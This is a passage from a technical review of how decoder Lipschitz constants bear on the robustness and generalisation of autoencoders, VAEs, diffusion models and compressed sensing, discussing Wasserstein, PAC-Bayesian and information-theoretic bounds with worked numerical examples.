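A steep decoder can be more robust than a gentle one. If R > 0.5, a decoder with L = 20 and a margin of 10 is guaranteed to keep the same token for errors up to 0.5, while one with L = 2 and a margin of 0.2 has that guarantee only up to 0.1. Multiplying all scores by ten multiplies m and L by ten but changes no decision. Limiting the Lipschitz constant of the scores is therefore of little use for text unless something also keeps the margins from shrinking.

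The radius R matters because a slope measured nearby may not hold farther away. Du and Ma give the example of a margin that varies as 1 + x − 100x². Its slope never exceeds 3 for x between −0.01 and 0.01. At x = 0.2, the margin is −2.8 and another token scores higher, although a slope limit of 3 would have kept the original token safe up to x = 1/3.

If the decoder reads tokens together, errors in the codes of surrounding tokens also matter. Du and Ma held the codes of eight tokens in each sequence fixed and partly mixed the rest with codes from another text. In three versions of ELF, a language model that generates continuous codes, between 1.1% and 2.4% of the tokens with unchanged codes came out differently. A guarantee for a whole sequence therefore has to cover noise in every token's code, which makes it weak. A sequence of 100 tokens with 500 coordinates each has 50,000 coordinates,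 so Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate has a typical length of about 224σ. A safe distance of 0.5 would cover typical noise only up to σ ≈ 0.002. Most noise of that length would not point toward a decision boundary, so the decoder's actual tolerance may be much greater. Du and Ma did not calculate certified radii for ELF.

Counting changed tokens can also exaggerate the damage, because tokens chosen by a small margin are the easiest to change and often matter least. Du and Ma replaced ELF's decoder with a linear map from each code to a token, which agreed with the original on 97.2% of tokens. They then corrected half of the disagreements in each text. Correcting the half with the smallest margins gave a worse language-model score than correcting a random half. On news summaries, correcting the half with the largest margins did better than random.

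### Typical errors, rare errors and the missing comparison

Perturbed FID, noise training and RB-LDC all concern average performance over random or generated errors, whereas a Lipschitz constant concerns the worst pair of codes, which may never come up in generation. If steepness in the decoder ruined 0.1% of a generator's images, about 50 of the 50,000 images in a typical FID test would be affected. The score would barely change, though the failures could still matter to users. To find out whether steepness causes such failures, researchers would have to examine the worst individual outputs and measure the decoder's Jacobian at their codes.

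The experiments described here also never change the decoder's sensitivity alone. Yang and colleagues came closest by fine-tuning the decoder of their finished tokenizer. For MAR-B, FID improved from 1.61 to 1.55 with guidance and worsened from 2.79 to 2.94 without it. They did not report whether fine-tuning made the decoder more or less sensitive.

A decisive test would freeze one encoder, train one generator on its codes, and train several decoders for that encoder, some with different amounts of noise and others with different Lipschitz limits. The decoders would need to reconstruct held-out images equally well. Each would then decode the same generated codes, so any differences in the outputs could come only from the decoders. A representation autoencoder would suit this test well because its encoder is already fixed.

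Researchers could measure each decoder's average sensitivity to the generator's actual errors and the largest steepness a search can find, then test which better predicts FID and which better predicts the worst images. The tanh example suggests that the decoders could rank in opposite orders on the two measures.

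## Does a Lipschitz bound help a model generalise?

A model generalises if it works on data it did not see in training. For an autoencoder, this can mean reconstructing new images about as accurately as training images. For a generator, it means producing outputs that follow the distribution behind the training data instead of repeating the training set. A decoder used to help recover an unknown image from a few measurements, such as a scanner's readings, must also work for images it was not trained on. Lipschitz constants appear in theorems about all three cases, but there is little experimental evidence that lowering the constant helps.

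### How far decoding can enlarge a mismatch

The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. A coupling of two distributions p and q is a way to draw pairs (x, x′) so that x follows p and x′ follows q. The distance is the smallest average gap within the pairs:

W(p, q) = min over couplings of E‖x − x′‖.

If p puts all its probability at 0 and q puts half at 0 and half at 3, half of it has to move a distance of 3, so W = 1.5.

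A decoder with Lipschitz constant L enlarges this distance by a factor of at most L. To prove it, take the best coupling of two code distributions q and p and decode both codes in every pair. The decoded pairs form a coupling of the output distributions, and the outputs in each pair are at most L times as far apart as the codes. The best coupling of the outputs can only be better, so

W(D#q, D#p) ≤ L × W(q, p),

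where D#q is the push-forward of q, the distribution of D(z) when z follows q.

Now let q be the distribution of codes that the encoder produces over all real data, and let p be the prior. Pairing each data point with its own reconstruction shows that real data and reconstructions are no further apart than the mean reconstruction error. By the triangle inequality,

W(real, generated) ≤ mean reconstruction error + L × W(q, p).

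With a reconstruction error of 0.5 and a mismatch of 0.2, the bound is 1.5 for L = 5 and 2.5 for L = 10. If the mismatch stays the same, halving L from 10 to 5 lowers the bound only if the reconstruction error rises by less than 1.

Both terms on the right of the inequality refer to the whole distribution of real data, of which a training set is only a sample. The inequality shows how errors add up, but we need a separate argument to connect them to training.

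### Wasserstein and Sinkhorn autoencoders

Tolstikhin, Bousquet and colleagues introduced the Wasserstein autoencoder in 2018. They showed that W(real, generated) equals the smallest mean reconstruction error among encoders whose codes match the prior exactly. Exact matching is hard to enforce, so they trained with a penalty instead:

mean reconstruction error + β × (some measure of the mismatch between codes and prior).

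Patrini, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) point out in *Sinkhorn AutoEncoders* that minimising this loss over encoders gives only a lower bound on the true distance, so a small loss does not ensure good samples. They proved that if the measure is the Wasserstein distance and its weight is at least L, the loss is an upper bound on the true distance for every encoder. Its minimum equals the true distance, provided that the encoders are flexible enough and no single data point has positive probability.

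For example, suppose codes are uniform between 0 and 1 and D(z) = 10z, so the generated data are uniform between 0 and 10. If the real data are uniform between 10 and 20, the true distance is 10. The encoder E(x) = x/10 reconstructs them perfectly, but its codes lie between 1 and 2, a mismatch of 1. Weighting this mismatch by 10, the decoder's Lipschitz constant, gives a loss of 10, equal to the true distance. A weight of 1 gives a loss of only 1.

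The constant in this theorem sets the weight of the penalty. The theorem does not imply that a decoder with a smaller constant generates better data. Patrini and colleagues note that the product of the layer norms is a large enough weight, but this product is often so much larger than the true constant that the penalty would far outweigh the reconstruction error.

Estimating the mismatch from samples is also difficult. With M codes from each distribution and k coordinates per code, the estimate's error shrinks only like M^(−1/k), so for k = 10 halving the error takes 1,024 times as many codes. Computing the estimate exactly takes time roughly proportional to M³. The Sinkhorn algorithm adds an entropy term, which reduces the time to about M². A strong enough entropy term makes the error shrink like M^(−1/2) for any k, but the result is then no longer close to the Wasserstein distance.

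Later work on these autoencoders uses the transport inequality in the same way. *Concurrent Density Estimation with Wasserstein Autoencoders* (2023) uses the decoder's Lipschitz continuity to bound how much a remaining latent error can grow in reconstruction. *A Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Autoencoders for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2024) shows that the generated distribution improves with more data at the same rate as the autoencoder if the generators are uniformly Lipschitz, meaning that a single constant bounds them all. Uniformity matters because if four times as much data halves the latent mismatch but the newly trained decoder has twice the constant, the bound does not improve.

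### Reconstructing new data

There is a simple reason to expect a Lipschitz bound to help with reconstruction. Suppose that a new image x is within h of a training image that the autoencoder reconstructs with error e. Let L_E and L_D be the constants of the encoder and decoder. The two reconstructions differ by at most L_E L_D h, so by the triangle inequality the error on x is at most

e + (1 + L_E L_D)h.

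This works well if every new image has a close neighbour in the training set. But if the data vary in d directions, halving h takes about 2^d times as many training images, or about a million times as many for d = 20.

Mbacke, Clerc and Germain (2023), in *Statistical Guarantees for Variational Autoencoders using PAC-Bayesian Theory*, prove guarantees for VAEs that do not need close neighbours. PAC-Bayesian theory bounds the expected error of a randomised predictor by its error on a sample plus a penalty for how far its distribution is from one fixed in advance. Chérief-Abdellatif, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *On PAC-Bayesian reconstruction guarantees for VAEs*, had already applied the theory to reconstruction, using networks with random weights. Mbacke and colleagues randomise the code instead, so the penalty is the KL term that VAE training already uses.

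Their guarantee uses the following quantities:

- n is the number of data points in the sample, and KLᵢ is the KL divergence from the prior to the posterior for the i-th point.
- Δ is the largest distance between any two possible data points.
- λ is a positive number chosen in advance, and α is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails.
- L_E now covers the encoder's mean and standard deviation together.

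With probability at least 1 − α, the mean reconstruction error on new data, measured as plain distance and not squared, is at most

mean error on the sample + (KL₁ + … + KLₙ + log(1/α))/λ + λΔ²/(8n) + L_E L_D Δ.

The Lipschitz constants appear only in the last term of the bound. The PAC-Bayesian argument bounds the error on a new image x when the decoder receives codes for a sample image xᵢ. Switching to the codes for x moves the posterior by a Wasserstein distance of at most L_E‖x − xᵢ‖, which changes the expected error by at most L_D times that distance. Mbacke and colleagues first prove a version with the average of ‖x − xᵢ‖, then replace the average with Δ.

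Another version covers data generated by applying a function with Lipschitz constant K to d Gaussian coordinates. It replaces Δ in the last term with K√((1 + a²)d), where a must be large enough that every coordinate in the sample probably lies between −a and a. For n = 20,000 and d = 10, keeping the added chance of failure to 1% requires a ≈ 5.7, so this factor is about 18K. The true average distance between such data points is at most 4.5K.

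### How tight the guarantee is

Mbacke and colleagues calculated the bound for two small datasets in the plane. One consists of two clusters centred at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the other of noisy points around a circle of radius 1.5. They limited both constants to 2 with orthonormal layers and GroupSort. The table shows the results for λ = n, which corresponds to the standard VAE loss.

| Part of the guarantee | Two clusters | Circle |
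|---|---|---|
| Mean error on the sample | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| KL term | 1.86 | 1.93 |
| λΔ²/(8n) | 0.89 | 1.81 |
| L_E L_D Δ | 10.67 | 15.20 |
| Total | 13.78 | 19.69 |
| Measured error on test data | 0.36 | 0.75 |

The total for the clusters is 38 times the measured error and five times the diameter of the data, which is 2.67. Even a decoder that always output the midpoint between the clusters would have an error of only about 1.

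The neighbour argument gives a much tighter bound for these data. With 50,000 training points, a new point is on average about 0.002 from its nearest neighbour, so even with L_E L_D = 4, its error typically exceeds that neighbour's by at most about 0.01.

More data cannot remove the problem. Let A be the average distance between a sample image and a new one, and let G be the guaranteed error in the version that uses average distances. Travelling from one image to the other by way of their reconstructions gives

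A ≤ mean error on the sample + L_E L_D A + mean error on new data.

The first two terms on the right are parts of G, and the third is at most G whenever the guarantee holds, so G is at least A/2 however good the autoencoder is. For comparison, a decoder that ignores its code and always outputs the average image has an error of at most A.

The guarantee holds for every encoder but only for one decoder, which must be chosen independently of the sample. Mbacke and colleagues therefore calculated the guarantee on 20,000 points kept out of training. A union bound can extend it to a finite set of decoders by adding the logarithm of the number of decoders to log(1/α). That logarithm is about 22 million if the set includes every possible setting of a million 32-bit weights, or 444 after division by λ = 50,000.

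Pinosky and Murphey (2024), in *Embodied Active Learning of Generative Sensor-Object Models*, extend the theorem to a robot arm that learns to recognise objects with a camera. Their decoder receives the arm's position along with the code. Its Lipschitz constant therefore appears twice in the extended theorem, once multiplied by the encoder's constant and once by the average distance between positions.

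### Guarantees for generated data

For data generated from the prior, the bound of Mbacke and colleagues no longer contains the encoder's constant. The last term becomes L_D times the average, over the sample, of

√(‖μ(xᵢ)‖² + ‖σ(xᵢ) − 1‖²).

This term is a Wasserstein distance between the posterior for xᵢ and the standard Gaussian prior, computed with squared distances instead of plain ones. It comes from the transport inequality, but it measures each posterior separately instead of the distribution of all codes together.

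The difference can be large. Suppose an encoder adds almost no noise and its codes, taken together, follow a 64-dimensional standard Gaussian. The overall mismatch is then nearly zero, but each posterior is about 11.3 from the prior, which adds 57 to the bound when L_D = 5. The average distance is zero only if every posterior equals the prior, which is complete posterior collapse.

Chen, Zhu and Shkurti (2025), in *Generalization in VAE and Diffusion Models*, do without the decoder's constant altogether. They also drop the assumptions that the decoder is fixed and the data are bounded. Averaged over random training sets, they prove that W(real, generated) is at most

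mean training error + √2 R × (average over i of √(KLᵢ + Iᵢ)),

with KLᵢ also averaged over training sets. The number R describes the distance between a real and a generated data point drawn independently. This distance must be sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that its fluctuations are no larger than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Iᵢ is the information that the reconstruction of xᵢ reveals about xᵢ beyond what the code contains. Since the decoder receives only the code, any such information must come from weights that training fitted to xᵢ.

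To compare the two results, Chen and colleagues rewrite the earlier one for bounded data. The coefficient of the square root of the average KL divergence is then Δ/√2 + √2 L_D in the earlier bound and Δ/√2 in theirs. For the two clusters, with Δ = 2.67 and L_D = 2, the coefficients are 4.7 and 1.9. The new bound does not need a Lipschitz decoder, but it does need randomness, because it has an extra term for Iᵢ, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this information can be infinite for deterministic networks.

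*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for VQ-VAEs* (2025) studies autoencoders with a codebook. The setup for its proof about Wasserstein distance requires the decoder only to be measurable, a condition that even a decoder with jumps can meet.

Chen and colleagues tested their bound on a VAE for handwritten digits. When they calculated the earlier bound from training data, it fell below the test loss, because that bound does not apply to a decoder trained on the same data. Their own bound stayed close to the test loss. Their estimate of Iᵢ also rose and fell with a memorisation score, which measures how much including an image in training raises the probability the model assigns to it.

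Neither theory can certify that a generator is nearly perfect. Both proofs replace the best coupling with independent pairs of real and generated data. For a perfect generator of the two clusters, such pairs are about 1.1 apart on average, although the Wasserstein distance is zero. The KL terms also do not shrink as the sample grows. In the bound of Mbacke and colleagues, the average KL divergence and λΔ²/(8n) together contribute at least Δ√(KL/2) for any λ. This equals Δ, the diameter of the data, when the KL divergence is 2. The VAEs that Kinoshita and colleagues trained on Fashion-MNIST had KL divergences of 9.5 or more.

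The same framework covers diffusion models, where gradually adding noise is the encoder and generation is the decoder. Running the process for longer brings the encoder's output closer to pure noise but gives the generator more opportunity to overfit. For 200 points from a Swiss roll, the best running time was between 0.4 and 0.6 in the paper's units. Chen and colleagues suggest controlling the Lipschitz constant of the denoising network with a gradient penalty, but they do not test this in their experiments.

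### Recovering an image from few measurements

Compressed sensing reconstructs an image x with N pixel values from m measurements, where m is much smaller than N. The measurements are y = Ax + η, where A is a known matrix and η is noise. Infinitely many images fit them, so reconstruction requires some knowledge of what images look like. Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, take this knowledge from a trained decoder. They search for the code ẑ whose decoded image would give measurements closest to y.

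Their theorem covers matrices with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/m. Let k be the number of code coordinates, L the decoder's constant, r the greatest code length that the search allows, and δ an extra error that the user accepts. If m is at least a fixed multiple of

k log(Lr/δ),

then with high probability

‖D(ẑ) − x‖ ≤ 6 × (smallest ‖D(z) − x‖ with ‖z‖ ≤ r) + 3‖η‖ + 2ε + 2δ,

where ε is how far the search falls short of the best possible fit to y.

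The proof covers the ball of codes with a grid fine enough that every output is within about δ of a decoded grid point. Because the decoder stretches distances by at most a factor of L, roughly (Lr/δ)^k grid points are enough. To keep the decoded points apart, a random matrix needs a number of measurements proportional to only the logarithm of the number of grid points.

Raising Lr/δ from a thousand to a million therefore only doubles the number of measurements, whereas a thousandfold increase in L makes the latent term in the Wasserstein bound a thousand times larger. A crude estimate of L does much less harm in compressed sensing. The units of the code do not matter there either, because L is multiplied by r.

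The theorem gives little reason to train a decoder with a small Lipschitz constant. Halving L reduces the number of measurements needed, m, by 0.7k times a constant. But if the smaller L moves the closest image the decoder can produce further from x, the error bound grows by six times that increase in distance. Bora and colleagues also prove a version for ReLU decoders that doesn't involve L, in which m grows with k times the number of layers times log N.

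In experiments on digits and faces, the method reached similar accuracy to Lasso, a standard method that assumes images are sparse, with 5 to 10 times fewer measurements. These experiments compared recovery methods, not decoders with different Lipschitz constants.

A smoother decoder might help more by making the search easier, which would lower ε. Liu and colleagues' Lipschitz penalty greatly reduced the error when they completed chairs from half of the surface points. This is the closest experimental support for a benefit in recovery, but the theorem does not explain it because ε is one of the theorem's assumed quantities.

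### Whether the constant itself matters

A loose bound could still be useful if it ranked models correctly. Mbacke and colleagues' results for the two clusters partly test this, because they trained nine VAEs with different weights on the KL term. The guarantees, recalculated with λ = n for every model, all lie between 13.6 and 13.8, while the test errors range from 0.11 to 0.36. All nine models had the same Lipschitz limits, so we cannot tell from these results whether a smaller constant goes with better generalisation.

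PAC-Bayesian bounds can be tighter than this. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Generative Models* (Mbacke, Clerc and Germain, 2023) reports informative bounds for Wasserstein GANs on synthetic data.

A small Lipschitz constant can also hurt a model. Accurate reconstruction requires L_E L_D to be close to 1 or higher. If the product is 0.5, the mean reconstruction error on both training and new data is at least about a quarter of the average distance between images. Barrett and colleagues' certified VAEs lost reconstruction quality under tight Lipschitz limits. When the data fall into separate groups, a decoder needs a large constant to avoid implausible outputs.

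A small gap between training and test error does not always mean that a decoder is accurate. A decoder that always outputs the same image has almost no gap, because it is about equally bad on both sets.

A Lipschitz assumption in a proof is also not evidence that smoothness causes good generalisation. Plain networks all have a finite Lipschitz constant, so the assumption excludes none of them. Chen and colleagues' theorem and the ReLU version of the compressed-sensing theorem reach similar conclusions without the constant, which suggests that in some cases the assumption only makes the proof easier.

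None of these studies varies the decoder's Lipschitz constant L and reports both training and held-out error, and no published experiment appears to have done so for a decoder alone. Such an experiment would need training sets of several sizes. If limiting L prevents overfitting, held-out error should be lowest at a moderate limit, and the advantage over an unrestricted decoder should be greatest when training data are scarce.
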